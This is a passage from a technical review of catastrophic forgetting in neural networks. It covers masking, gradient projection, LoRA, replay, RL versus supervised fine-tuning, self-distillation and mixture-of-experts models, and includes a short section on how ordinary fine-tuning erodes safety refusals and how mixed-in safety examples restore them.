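The most restrictive requirement is that someone must identify each input's task so that the network can apply the right mask. Trying every mask would produce one answer per task, with no reliable way to choose between them, because the network was never trained to compare classes from different tasks. Mallya and Lazebnik also tried pruning whole filters, the units of a convolutional network that detect patterns in images, which lets one network compute the answers for all tasks at once. But they could remove only about 30% of the filters without substantially reducing accuracy on ImageNet. This left room for one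 extra task, and the error on cars was 34.8%.

### Masks on units, and networks that grow

Hard attention to the task (HAT), from Serrà, Surís and colleagues (2018), in *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting with Hard Attention to the Task*, learns a mask over units rather than weights. Each unit has a number for each task, which a steep sigmoid turns into a value a close to 0 or 1 that multiplies the unit's output. HAT records the highest value that each unit has had in any earlier task. When a new task trains the weight from unit j to unit i, HAT multiplies its gradient by

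1 − min(a_i, a_j)

A weight therefore freezes only if an old task used the units at both ends. If the task did not use one of those units, the mask sets that unit's output to zero, so changing the weight cannot affect the task. When old tasks have used 10% of the units in each of two neighbouring layers, only 1% of the weights between them are frozen. When they have used 50%, 25% of the weights are frozen.

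HAT also penalises a task for using units that no earlier task used, but not for reusing old ones. This saves capacity and encourages tasks to share features. On random sequences of eight image collections, Serrà and colleagues reported 45–80% less forgetting than competing methods. The guarantee is only approximate, because the masks are not exactly 0 or 1. If the mask values at both ends of a weight are 0.9, a tenth of the gradient still reaches that weight.

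According to *AdaHAT* (2026), methods of this kind work well while capacity lasts but deteriorate drastically once a long sequence of tasks has used it up. The method it proposes gives up strict protection of earlier tasks' weights, allowing small, controlled changes to them so that the network can keep learning. This method outperformed HAT, especially on long sequences.

Progressive networks add a new network for each task, so they don't run out of capacity. They freeze the earlier networks, and each layer of the new one also receives the outputs of the corresponding older layers. Answers on earlier tasks stay exactly the same, but the total size grows with each task. If every new network connects to all the earlier ones, ten tasks require ten networks and 45 sets of connections between them.

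### Removing the harmful part of an update

Under the one-step formula, a small weight change Δθ moves an old output by ∇f(x_old) · Δθ. Old outputs therefore stay the same, to first order, if the change is perpendicular to their gradients. Orthogonal gradient descent (OGD) enforces this by subtracting the part of each new gradient that lies in the span of the old outputs' gradients (Farajtabar, Azizan and colleagues, 2019, *Orthogonal Gradient Descent for Continual Learning*).

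For one stored gradient v and a new gradient g, the part of g that points along v is (g · v / v · v) v. Removing it leaves

g̃ = g − (g · v / v · v) v

In the small example, the old output has the gradient (1, 1, 0) and the new one (0, 1, 1). Their inner product is 1, and the old gradient's with itself is 2, so OGD subtracts half of the old gradient:

(0, 1, 1) − ½ (1, 1, 0) = (−0.5, 0.5, 1)

A step of this size leaves the old output unchanged (−0.5 + 0.5 = 0) and raises the new one by 0.5 + 1 = 1.5. Without the projection, the step would have raised the new output by 2 and the old one by 1. The new output needed to rise by only 1, so two thirds of the projected step corrects it. Unlike the EWC solution, this one changes all three weights, but the changes to the first two cancel on the old input.

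With several old examples, OGD turns their gradients into a set of mutually perpendicular directions and removes the new gradient's component along each. If anything remains, a small enough step against it still reduces the new loss. The more the new gradient overlaps with the old ones, the less the network can learn from it.

OGD stores the gradients of outputs because the gradient of the loss shrinks towards zero as the network learns an example.

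Farajtabar and colleagues compared methods on sequences of five tasks, storing 200 gradients. The table shows the accuracy on the first task after training on all five. In the last column, each pair of digits had its own output layer:

| Method | Shuffled pixels | Rotated digits | Split MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent | 60.6% | 62.9% | 88.2% |
| EWC | 64.5% | 61.9% | 90.2% |
| OGD | 79.5% | 75.6% | 98.6% |
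| All tasks together | 93.2% | 92.1% | 99.6% |

OGD clearly outperformed EWC in all three tests, but on shuffled pixels a method that stores old examples did even better, at 85.5%. All the methods failed badly when tasks were very different, such as digits rotated by more than 90°.

Storing gradients takes a lot of memory. Each stored gradient contains a number for every weight in the network, or about 90,000 in these experiments, whereas the image it came from has 784 pixels. *Mitigating Forgetting in Continual Learning with Selective Gradient Projection* (2026) notes that the computation for each update also grows with the number of stored gradients times the number of weights.

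Farajtabar and colleagues saved space by storing only the gradient of the correct class's score for each old example. This leaves the other classes' scores free to change. With a shared output layer, a new class's score on an old image could rise above the correct class's score even if the latter stayed the same.

### When the guarantee holds

Bennani, Doan and Sugiyama (2020), in *Generalisation Guarantees for Continual Learning with Orthogonal Gradient Descent*, proved that in the linearised regime, OGD leaves the network's output on every stored example exactly unchanged, no matter how many tasks follow. Gradients are constant in this regime, so every update, and therefore the sum of all updates, is perpendicular to the stored gradients. The theorem covers only the examples whose gradients are in memory.

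A network with just two weights shows what goes wrong when the gradients do change. Let its output on an old input be the product uv, with both weights equal to 1. The gradient is (1, 1), so OGD allows changes that raise u and lower v by the same amount, a. The output then becomes

(1 + a)(1 − a) = 1 − a²

The output falls by only 0.01 when a is 0.1, but by 0.25 when a is 0.5. Taking smaller steps along the same line gives the same result, because the stored gradient is still (1, 1). Recomputing the gradient after each small step would curve the path away from the line and keep the product close to 1, but this requires the old input.

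Bennani and colleagues tested a version called OGD+, which keeps some old examples and adds freshly computed gradients for them after each task. The average forgetting, in percentage points, was:

| Test | OGD | OGD+ |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled pixels, 15 tasks | 9.7 | 6.0 |
| Rotated digits, 15 tasks | 17.8 | 8.6 |
| Split CIFAR-100, 20 tasks | 20.9 | 21.6 |
| Bird species, 10 tasks | 13.0 | 12.9 |

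Out-of-date gradients caused a good part of the forgetting on digits. The other two tests showed no improvement, which the researchers attribute to those networks having many more weights per training example, so their gradients changed less. But if the gradients barely changed, something else must have caused the 13–21 points of forgetting that remained. The limited memory is one likely cause, since most old examples had no stored gradient.

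OGD was also not the most accurate method on these harder tests. On the bird species, it averaged 58%, compared with 62% for EWC and 54% for plain training.

The optimiser can also break the guarantee. Adam and RMSProp rescale each weight's update separately, which can give a projected step a component along the old gradients. For example, if the first entry of the step (−0.5, 0.5, 1) were halved, the step would raise the old output by 0.25.

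### Storing layer inputs instead of gradients

Gradient projection memory (GPM), from Saha, Garg and Roy (2021), in *Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning*, provides similar protection with much less storage. It relies on the fact that the gradient for a layer's weights on one example is

δ xᵀ

where x is the input to that layer and δ is the training signal at its units. Every row of this matrix is a multiple of x. To protect an old example, it is therefore enough to know the inputs it gave to each layer. GPM works as follows:

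1. After a task, pass a sample of its examples through the network and collect the inputs to each layer.
2. Use singular value decomposition to find the main directions of these inputs, and keep just enough of them to account for a chosen fraction of the inputs' squared size.
3. During the next task, remove from each layer's gradient G the part that lies along the stored directions M, leaving G − G M Mᵀ.
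4. After that task, add any important new directions to M.

For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 units, Orthogonal Gradient Descent (OGD) stores a million numbers per gradient, while Gradient Projection Memory (GPM) stores 1,000 per direction. The layer's input space has only 1,000 mutually perpendicular directions, so GPM never stores more than a million numbers for it.

If the stored directions cover the old inputs completely, projected updates leave the network's outputs for those inputs exactly unchanged, even outside the linearised regime. A projected update to the first layer does not change z for any old input, so that layer's features stay the same. The second layer then receives the same inputs as before, and the same argument applies to each later layer. This holds for steps of any size, provided the offsets are frozen and the optimiser preserves the projection. In line with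 this, Saha and colleagues note that GPM can use higher learning rates than OGD.

The protection is also stricter than necessary, because it preserves every hidden unit's response, not just the final answer. Once the old inputs to a layer span every direction in its input space, that layer can no longer learn. GPM avoids this by leaving the less important directions unprotected, so new training can still change old answers somewhat.

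Saha and colleagues found that GPM matched or beat leading methods on several image collections. But Hidekel and Raviv measured only about 10% accuracy on Split CIFAR-100 when they used GPM with a frozen image network and a shared output layer. This is roughly the score of a network that remembered only the last of the ten tasks. They attribute the result to a mismatch between the directions that GPM protects and the vulnerable outputs. The directions that GPM discards may also contribute. In features of this kind, a single direction accounted for about 65% of the squared size, so the directions that GPM keeps may mostly describe what all photographs have in common and leave the differences between classes unprotected.

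### Low-rank adapters in language models

The most common way to restrict updates in large language models is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), although its main purpose is to make fine-tuning cheaper. It freezes a pretrained weight matrix W and adds the product of two small trainable matrices:

W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns and the rank r is 16, then B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows. Together they have about 131,000 weights, or 0.8% of the 16.8 million in W.

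Limiting the rank of a weight change does not limit the number of inputs that the change affects. The adapter adds B(Ax) to the layer's output, so an input x is sure to be unaffected, whatever B is, only if x is perpendicular to every row of A. In the small example, an adapter with A = (0, 1, 1) and B = 0.5 makes exactly the change that corrupted the old answer. A plain gradient step on one example already has rank one in each fully connected layer, since it is a multiple of δxᵀ, so even a rank limit of one allows the interference that such a step can cause.

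Restricting weight changes to a low rank, as LoRA does, limits how many different changes can accumulate over a long run of training. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024), Biderman, Portes and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 models on programming and mathematics. With the usual low ranks, LoRA learned the new material substantially less well than full fine-tuning did, but it kept more of the model's ability on other tasks, such as common-sense reasoning. It also reduced forgetting more than dropout or weight decay did. Full fine-tuning changed the weights by matrices whose rank was 10 to 100 times that of typical LoRA settings. LoRA's better retention thus came with weaker learning, much as it did for the uniform penalty in the two-task formula.

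Because the original weights stay frozen, removing the adapter restores the old model exactly. PackNet offers the same guarantee and has the same limitation, since the system needs a way to choose when to use the adapter. The guarantee no longer holds if a developer leaves the adapter on for every input or merges it into W.

An adapter can also use projection. If every row of A is perpendicular to the old inputs to its layer, BAx is zero for those inputs, so the adapter cannot change the layer's output on them, whatever B becomes. This is GPM's rule applied to A. But a pretrained language model's old inputs come from a very large body of text, which the person fine-tuning it usually does not have.

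*OPLoRA* (2025) uses only the pretrained weight matrix W to choose which directions to protect. It finds the directions that W amplifies most and keeps the adapter perpendicular to them on both its input and output sides. This preserves W's effect on those directions exactly, but the adapter can still change the answers to old inputs that also have components in other directions. Suppose W multiplies a first coordinate by 3 and a second by 1, and the method protects only the first. The input (1, 1) originally gives (3, 1), but the adapter can still change the second number to anything. How well this protects old knowledge depends on how much of it lies in the strongest directions, which we can't determine from the weights alone.

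Adapters can also be confined to certain layers, which leaves the features computed in earlier layers unchanged. But later layers still receive changed inputs, so changing even one layer can alter the answer to any question. Limiting an update's effect to particular inputs requires a network that selects which weights to use based on the input, as memory layers do.

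## Why does rehearsing old data work, and what can stand in for it?

Replay works by correcting damage to old outputs. A training step on new data may still change an old output, but the network then makes errors on the old examples mixed into the training data, and gradient descent reduces those errors too.

### How old examples undo the damage

In the small example, the old input has features (1, 1, 0) and the new one has (0, 1, 1). A step on the new input corrected its output but raised the old output from 1 to 1.5. Suppose the network now alternates between the two inputs, with the same learning rate of 0.5:

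| Trained on | Weights | Old output (should be 1) | New output (should be 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 1 | 0.5 |
| New input | (0.5, 1, 0.5) | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Old input | (0.25, 0.75, 0.5) | 1 | 1.25 |
| New input | (0.25, 0.875, 0.625) | 1.125 | 1.5 |
| Old input | (0.19, 0.81, 0.625) | 1 | 1.44 |

Each round leaves a quarter of the previous error. The weights approach (1/6, 5/6, 2/3), which is also where orthogonal gradient descent ends up.

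More generally, if the two feature vectors have the same length and a cosine similarity of s, each round of such steps multiplies the error by s². Bringing the error below 1% of its starting value takes four rounds when s is 0.5 and 22 rounds when s is 0.9. Less overlap therefore makes the repair faster, but the features don't have to be disjoint as long as some set of weights fits both inputs.

Rehearsing a stored example also protects similar old inputs that the network no longer sees, because corrections spread through overlapping features just as the damage does. In one example, two old inputs and a new one all have feature vectors of length 1. The new input has an overlap of 0.5 with each old one, and the old ones have an overlap of 0.8 with each other. Training on the new input alone until its output rises by 1 raises both old outputs by 0.5. If the network also trains on one of the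 old inputs, so that the new output still rises by 1 but that old output ends up unchanged, the other old output rises by only 0.13.

With a shared output layer, replayed examples also push the old classes' scores back up and let the network compare classes from different tasks.

### Complementary learning systems

The best-known argument for interleaving old and new examples comes from research on human memory. Damage to the hippocampus and nearby parts of the brain disrupts recent memories but spares older ones. A patient known as HM, who had these areas removed from both sides of his brain, could barely remember anything that happened after the operation or in the weeks and months before it, but his older memories seemed intact.

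McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995), in *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*, explained this pattern with two systems that learn at different speeds. The hippocampal system stores a new experience quickly, then repeatedly reinstates the memory in the neocortex, changing the connections there a little each time. Remote memories consist of these accumulated changes, which may take 15 years or more to build up. Slow learning is useful because artificial networks discover the structure shared by many items only if they learn each item gradually and interleave it with the others. A separate fast system lets the brain learn something at once without disrupting that structure.

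*A complementary systems account of word learning* describes the same constraint on trained networks, which can learn a new mapping only if it is presented many times, interleaved with old ones. *Sleep prevents catastrophic forgetting in spiking neural networks* gives an example from a network whose units communicate by brief pulses, as neurons do. When the network learned two tasks in sequence, its score on the first fell to 0.52, no better than chance. Interleaved training let it learn the second task without forgetting the first.

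In machine learning, a replay buffer usually holds old examples while the network trains directly on new ones. In the account by McClelland and colleagues, the fast store instead holds new memories and feeds them slowly to the network.

### What to keep in the buffer

Reservoir sampling is a common way to fill a small buffer. If the buffer holds M examples, the nth example to arrive enters with probability M/n and replaces a random one, so every example seen so far has the same chance of being in it. But a buffer of 500 photographs covering 100 classes has only five per class, and the network can memorise those five without retaining much about the rest of the class.

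Dark experience replay (DER++) gets more out of each example by also storing the scores z that the network gave it at the time. The loss is

loss on new examples + α‖f(x) − z‖² + β × loss on stored labels

where x is a stored input and α and β set the strengths. The scores contain more information than the label. For a photograph of a husky, for instance, they might record that the network also considered it rather wolf-like. They can't say anything useful about classes that arrived later, however.

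Another option is to train a second network to generate inputs that resemble the old ones, and let the old classifier label them. This avoids storing the originals, but the generator also has to keep learning, so it can forget too, and any flaws in its examples carry into the next round of training.

### Penalising changes in the outputs

Function-space methods use old inputs to keep the network's outputs from changing. Learning without forgetting trains the network to keep reproducing its earlier outputs. In its original form, it records these outputs on the new task's inputs, so it needs no old data. How well it prevents forgetting therefore depends on how well those inputs substitute for the old ones.

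Hidekel and Raviv compared it with their own spectral method, which protects only the patterns of output change that are most exposed to drift. After each task, the method computes the k leading eigenvectors u₁, …, u_k of the kernel among a set of stored inputs, called probes, and records the outputs f_old on them. During later training, it adds the penalty

(μ/k) × [(u₁ · Δf)² + … + (u_k · Δf)²],  with Δf = f − f_old

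and leaves all other changes free. Their main test used five tasks of two classes each, with a shared output layer. The networks were small: a fully connected one for digits and a convolutional one with about 200,000 weights for photographs. The results are averages over five to ten random starts:

| Method | Split-MNIST accuracy | Forgetting (points) | Split-CIFAR-10 accuracy | Forgetting (points) |
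|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 19.7% | 99.6 | 17.5% | 85.8 |
| Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) | 19.8% | 99.5 | 18.7% | 88.7 |
| Synaptic intelligence | 22.2% | 96.4 | 17.8% | 85.5 |
| Replay | 56.7% | 53.3 | 21.5% | 82.7 |
| DER++ | 65.9% | 42.0 | 28.4% | 78.6 |
| Learning without forgetting | 80.3% | 23.9 | 29.0% | 77.4 |
| Spectral penalty | 77.9% | 11.3 | 32.0% | 51.6 |

The two weight penalties barely helped. After learning the digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, a network trained with EWC could still tell the old classes apart fairly well, with 84.4% accuracy when the choice was limited to them. But with all ten classes available, it assigned 98.7% of old images to a new class. The spectral penalty reduced that share to zero and kept old-class accuracy at 93.5%. EWC's importance estimates correlated almost perfectly (0.996) with each weight's influence on the exposed patterns,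 so it was protecting the right weights. But it restrained each weight separately, and their remaining movements still added up to a large change in the output.

The spectral method's low forgetting on digits came partly from learning less. If forgetting is the average fall in accuracy over the first four tasks, the table implies that accuracy just after training on each task averaged about 99% with Learning without Forgetting and 87% with the spectral penalty. On photographs, the averages are about 91% and 73%.

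Which method does better also depends on how many old inputs are stored. In a separate test on digits, the spectral method with 50 protected patterns scored higher than learning without forgetting when both had 50 probes (84.6% against 80.3%), but lower when both had 200 (88.3% against 92.4%). Concentrating the penalty seems to help when few old inputs are available. Both methods keep old inputs in this comparison, so neither is an alternative to storing data. The replay runs scored lower, but it is unclear whether they had the same amount of memory, so their scores are harder to interpret.

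Scores on the photographs were all poor, given that a network could get 20% by classifying only the last pair of classes correctly. The two function-space methods both scored about 40% on 100 classes with a frozen pretrained network and 20 probes.

### Choosing which features to hold in place

Faber, Filus and Pawela (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Induce Local Geometry for Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting*, penalise changes in the features instead of the outputs. Their method, SAGA, uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that re-encodes features as a code with few non-zero entries. It works as follows:

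1. After each task, save a snapshot of the replay buffer and train a sparse autoencoder on the network's features for those images.
2. For each image, use the derivatives of the code to find the directions in which a change in the features would alter the code most.
3. Discard the autoencoder, but keep the images, features and directions.
4. During later tasks, penalise feature changes along those directions, and also replay images from the latest snapshot with their labels.

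The researchers divided each collection into ten tasks with a shared output layer. The buffer held 500 images, or 5,120 for TinyImageNet. ER-ACE is a version of replay that changes the loss on new examples so that it suppresses old classes less. The final accuracies, averaged over three runs, were:

| Method | CIFAR-100, pretrained | Birds, pretrained | ImageNet-R, pretrained | CIFAR-100, from scratch | TinyImageNet, from scratch |
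|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 9.8% | 9.0% | 9.3% | 8.4% | 6.8% |
| Replay | 45.6% | 64.2% | 52.9% | 18.3% | 25.1% |
| ER-ACE | 63.9% | 56.9% | 57.1% | 32.2% | 32.4% |
| DER++ | 57.2% | 68.9% | 58.4% | 36.3% | 29.9% |
| SAGA | 76.0% | 73.7% | 61.6% | 28.5% | 28.3% |

With pretrained networks, SAGA beat the best replay method by 12.2, 4.8 and 3.2 points. With networks trained from scratch, it was less accurate than DER++ and ER-ACE, although it forgot far less on TinyImageNet (12.8 points against at least 30.0). A plausible reason is that a pretrained network starts with features worth preserving, while a new one still has to change its features a lot. But the two groups of tests also used different architectures, so they don't isolate the effect of pretraining.

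SAGA had more memory than its rivals. It keeps every snapshot, so by the tenth task it holds nine sets of 500 images, with some repeats, as well as their features and directions. Without the earlier snapshots, its accuracy on ImageNet-R fell from 61.6% to 53.7%.

The sparse autoencoder accounted for only part of the gains. Faber and colleagues replaced its directions with random ones and got 71.7%, 70.7% and 61.1% on the three pretrained tests, still better than every replay method in the table. The autoencoder's directions gave 76.1%, 72.6% and 61.4% under the same weighting. On CIFAR-100, directions taken from the classifier's own weights did better still, at 77.3%. Under this weighting, random directions gave about half of the improvement over the best replay method on birds, nearly two thirds on CIFAR-100 and almost nine tenths on ImageNet-R. So much of the benefit seems to come from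 combining replay with stored features, whichever directions the penalty protects.

### When nobody has the old data

Replay is harder to apply to language models because, as *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) notes, the past data may be unavailable. Researchers have therefore asked whether the choice of new training data can reduce forgetting.

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce answers from an outside source. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. This is called on-policy training because the data come from the model's current policy. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-weight Qwen 2.5 model on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, trying dozens of settings for each method. When the two methods performed equally well on the new task, reinforcement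 learning had left scores on unrelated tests almost unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning had lowered them substantially. The gap was widest in mathematics.

Their explanation is that a task often has many correct answers, and reinforcement learning favours those the model already finds likely. Suppose a model gives three correct answers to a question with probabilities of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, and wrong answers the remaining 0.4. A reward for correctness alone can be satisfied by scaling up the correct answers to 0.67, 0.17 and 0.17. If every demonstration uses the third answer, supervised fine-tuning moves all the probability there. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution is from another:

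KL(p‖q) = sum of p ln(p/q) over all answers

The new distribution diverges from the original by 0.51 in the first case and 2.30 in the second. Shenfeld and colleagues proved that, under idealised conditions, reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the correct policy that diverges least from the original.

They also found that KL(original‖fine-tuned), averaged over inputs from the new task, predicted forgetting. It explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image network and 71% in the language models. In the image network, the size of the weight changes explained at most 58%. The theorem concerns the reverse divergence, KL(fine-tuned‖original), which explained 93% in the same network.

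Two further tests suggest that the distribution a model learns determines how much it forgets. In one, supervised training on labels chosen to minimise the divergence caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. In the other, training language models only on their own correct answers, with no penalty for wrong ones, caused about as little forgetting as full reinforcement learning.

Sparse updates did not explain the difference. Earlier work had found that reinforcement learning changes relatively few of a model's weights. Shenfeld and colleagues traced this to the 16-bit number format used in training, which rounds very small changes away. Models trained with 32-bit numbers performed identically to those trained with 16-bit numbers, but their updates were not sparse.

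### Why demonstrations can overwrite other behaviour

*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) analyses a model whose output distribution is a mixture of old and new behaviour,

q = β × old + (1 − β) × new

Supervised training on new data alone minimises KL(new‖q), which is zero only when β, the old behaviour's share, is zero. Training therefore drives β to zero, even though the model can represent both behaviours. If a fraction α of the training data came from the old behaviour instead, the best β would be α, so in this model even a little replay changes where training ends up.

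*Retaining by Doing* (2025) found, in simulations with simple bell curves, that supervised training could forget less than reinforcement learning when the original policy had a single peak. Reinforcement learning was more robust when the policy had several peaks, which is probably closer to a language model. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) shows, in a linear classifier, that demonstrations can cause forgetting even if all their labels are correct, because fitting the style of the answers can shift the boundary between meanings.

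### A model as its own teacher

Reinforcement learning needs a reward, which many tasks lack. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) proposed a way to train on-policy from demonstrations instead. The same model serves as both student and teacher. The student sees only the question and writes an answer. The teacher also sees a demonstration, and assigns probabilities to the next word at each point in the student's answer. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's, so they change more slowly.

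This method, self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), learned new tasks better than supervised fine-tuning in experiments and forgot substantially less. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) applies a similar idea to programming tasks, where its on-policy method balanced learning and forgetting better than standard reinforcement learning. Supervised training on the teacher's successful answers learned less and forgot more, which suggests that the student needs to train on its own answers even when the teacher is good.

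The teacher still has to suit the student. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) derives that any mismatch between the teacher's distribution and the closest policy with the same success rate causes extra forgetting. The derivation assumes that forgetting depends on KL divergence, so it isn't separate evidence for that link.

### Is on-policy training really the reason?

Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, argue that much of the forgetting attributed to supervised fine-tuning comes from its settings. They trained a Qwen 2.5 model with 7 billion weights on tool use, using two sets of settings. The version trained with a lower learning rate and smaller batches scored 1.03 points lower on the new task, or about one question in a test of 97, but 9.27 points higher on earlier abilities. In another experiment, a Llama 3.1 model fine-tuned with suitable settings did as well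 on the new task as one trained with reinforcement learning, with essentially no loss elsewhere.

Supervised fine-tuning was highly competitive with SDFT when the settings for each were chosen by adding the gain on the new task to the change in old abilities. SDFT worked across a wider range of settings, but it also caused a lot of forgetting when the settings were poor.

This weakens the claim that on-policy data are necessary, but it doesn't fully explain the earlier results. Shenfeld and colleagues had also tried many settings and compared the best trade-offs. They found the widest gap in mathematics, which was not one of Joshi and colleagues' three main training tasks. The two accounts may also be compatible, since gentler fine-tuning probably keeps a model closer to its original distribution.

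Reinforcement learning doesn't reliably prevent forgetting either. In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026), Luo, Wang and colleagues trained image-and-text models on five recent tasks in sequence, including navigation, geometry and financial charts, and the models forgot catastrophically. The researchers suspect that earlier studies underestimated the problem by using older data sets, which may have been in the models' pretraining data.

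They also dispute how to measure the divergence. Many reinforcement learning algorithms penalise divergence from an earlier policy on the current task's inputs. In their experiments, this penalty slowed new learning without preventing forgetting. What matters, they argue, is divergence on old inputs, and they prove that the old task's average reward changes by at most

B √(H × D / 2)

where B is the range of possible rewards, H is the maximum answer length in tokens (words or parts of words), and D is the average divergence per token on the old task. The bound is very loose for long answers. With rewards between 0 and 1 and answers of up to 1,000 tokens, D would have to be below 0.00002 to guarantee a loss of no more than 0.1. Still, it shows why divergence on new inputs can mislead: a model may barely change there and change a great deal on old ones.

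*CFA* (2026) reports that similar models trained by reinforcement learning lost up to 36% of their original score on the worst-affected test with a divergence penalty, and up to 94% with EWC. The paper's method, which replaces old data with "content-free anchors", kept the worst loss below 10% in all nine combinations of task and model size.

### Google's sleep framework

Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Need Sleep*, combine self-distillation with a network that grows. Google Research's *The sleep framework* presented the approach to a wider audience in October 2026. The model has blocks of weights that update at different speeds, and what it learns moves gradually from fast blocks to slower ones. Before a fast block changes, the model goes through a consolidation phase:

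1. Compute the fast block's next update, but don't apply it yet.
2. Add a small expert, a low-rank set of new weights, to the next slower block.
3. Train only this expert, so that the model with the update gives the same answers as the model without it. The training text comes from the model itself.
4. Apply the update and clear the experts that earlier sleep phases added to the fast block.

The third step works like a function-space penalty with generated inputs in place of old data. It also rewards the new model for completing the old model's texts as the old model would. Freezing the other weights during this step doesn't guarantee that old answers stay the same, because the new expert and the fast block's update can both change them. Protection depends on how well the generated text covers what the old model had learned.

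In a second phase, called dreaming, the model writes synthetic training examples and learns to produce ones that improve its performance. When the model studied 200 passages, dreaming raised its accuracy on questions about them from 36.2% to 46.2%. SEAL, the earlier method that dreaming builds on, reached 43.2%. These figures measure how well the model learned new facts, not how much it forgot.

In the more relevant test, the model had to learn to translate two unfamiliar languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other. A model that only kept the material in its prompt lost most of what it had gained. With three levels of consolidation, the model did nearly as well as when it learned each language separately. The drawback is that each sleep phase adds weights to some blocks, or the developer has to reserve those weights in advance.

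### How ordinary fine-tuning can weaken safety training

Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, and later fine-tuning can weaken that behavior, just as it can weaken performance on any earlier task. This can happen even when the new examples are harmless. If they all show the model helpfully answering ordinary requests, they make it more inclined to answer requests in general.

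An invented example shows how this works. Suppose a model decides whether to comply using two features: one is 1 for any request, and the other measures how harmful the request looks. The probability of complying is 1/(1 + e^(−score)), where the score is the weighted sum of the features. The weights start at (2, −4). Fine-tuning on harmless requests then raises their score from 2 to 4, which changes only the first weight. If the training data also include openly harmful requests with refusals, the second weight has to change as well, and the weights become (4, −6):

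| Request | Features | Before fine-tuning | Harmless examples only | Safety examples mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | (1, 0) | 88% comply | 98% | 98% |
| Openly harmful | (1, 1) | 12% comply | 50% | 12% |
| Harmful but disguised | (1, 0.75) | 27% comply | 73% | 38% |

Mixing safety examples into the fine-tuning data fully restores refusals for the kinds of requests those examples cover, without undoing the new learning. Refusals of disguised requests recover only partly, since the replayed examples don't include any. A developer without the original safety data could collect harmful requests, record how the model refuses them before fine-tuning begins, and use these as replacement examples.

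Standard checks for forgetting can miss this kind of damage. Joshi and colleagues include two safety tests among their nine categories of earlier abilities, one for resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) and one for refusing harmful requests. But they choose settings by the average score. If the categories count equally, a 27-point fall in refusals lowers that average by only 3 points, and a 3-point gain on the new task would offset it.

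## Do mixture-of-experts and memory layers stop forgetting in language models?

Many large language models use sparsity, mainly because it reduces the computation needed to train them. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and each token uses only a few of them. If different kinds of text used different experts, training on one kind would not change the experts used for the others. In practice, MoE models forget somewhat less than ordinary ones, but they still forget a lot. Memory layers divide a model into much smaller pieces, and they have reduced forgetting further when training changes only carefully chosen pieces.

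### What a mixture-of-experts layer leaves shared

Most language models are transformers. They turn each token into a vector, its embedding, and pass the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention lets a token take in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes each token separately. An MoE layer replaces this feed-forward network with many experts and a router:

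1. The router gives every expert a score for the token's vector x.
2. The k experts with the highest scores process x, and the others do nothing.
3. A softmax turns the selected scores into weights α, and the layer outputs

x + Σ α_e × expert_e(x)

An expert that does not process a token gets no training signal from it. But all tokens share the embeddings, the attention weights, the router and the output layer, so training on one token can interfere with the model's output for another even if the two use different experts. Changes in lower layers can also alter a token's vector enough that the router picks different experts.

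Different tokens often use the same experts, too. Chu, Pai and Ma (2026), in *Nested Sparsity for Scalable Pretraining and Continual Learning*, trained a 24-layer MoE model that routes each token to 3 of 24 experts per layer. If routers chose at random, two tokens would share no expert in about 66% of layers, but only about one pair in 24,000 would share no expert in any layer. A passage of 50 tokens would usually use all 24 experts in a given layer. Real routers don't choose at random, but developers balance them so that every expert gets a similar number of tokens, which makes it harder to reserve an expert for one kind of text.

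Each training step in this study also combined about a million tokens, so with balanced routing each expert would train on about 131,000 of them. A typical step therefore changes every expert, even though each token uses only some of them.

### How much less do sparse models forget?

In their October 2026 study, Chu and colleagues also introduced NESTOR, an architecture that makes attention sparse as well. Each of its layers has eight columns, and each column has its own attention weights and experts. A router sends each token to some of the columns, where it can attend only to tokens in the same column.

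The researchers compared NESTOR with the MoE model and a dense model. The two sparse models store about 2.4 billion weights and use about 0.5 billion of them per token. The dense model has about 1 billion weights and uses all of them for every token. All three had reached similar losses in pretraining on general web text. The researchers then trained copies of each on 0.5 billion tokens of books, mathematics, code or German. They froze the routers in the sparse models and trained everything else.

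They measured forgetting as the rise in the average next-token loss on unseen web text. In half of the runs, a quarter of the training tokens came from the old web text:

| New data | Dense | MoE | NESTOR | Dense, replay | MoE, replay | NESTOR, replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books | 0.252 | 0.229 | 0.217 | 0.058 | 0.053 | 0.049 |
| Mathematics | 0.134 | 0.110 | 0.106 | 0.063 | 0.057 | 0.053 |
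| Code | 0.385 | 0.296 | 0.294 | 0.106 | 0.091 | 0.088 |
| German | 0.494 | 0.410 | 0.398 | 0.120 | 0.102 | 0.101 |
| Average forgetting | 0.316 | 0.261 | 0.254 | 0.087 | 0.076 | 0.073 |
| Average gain on new data | 0.735 | 0.734 | 0.732 | 0.696 | 0.687 | 0.687 |

Without replay, the dense model forgot 21% more than the MoE model, and NESTOR forgot 3% less than MoE. All three improved about equally on the new data, so the sparse models did not forget less just because they learned less. But they still forgot a good deal. Perplexity on web text (the exponential of the loss) rose by about 37% in the dense model, 30% in the MoE model and 29% in NESTOR.

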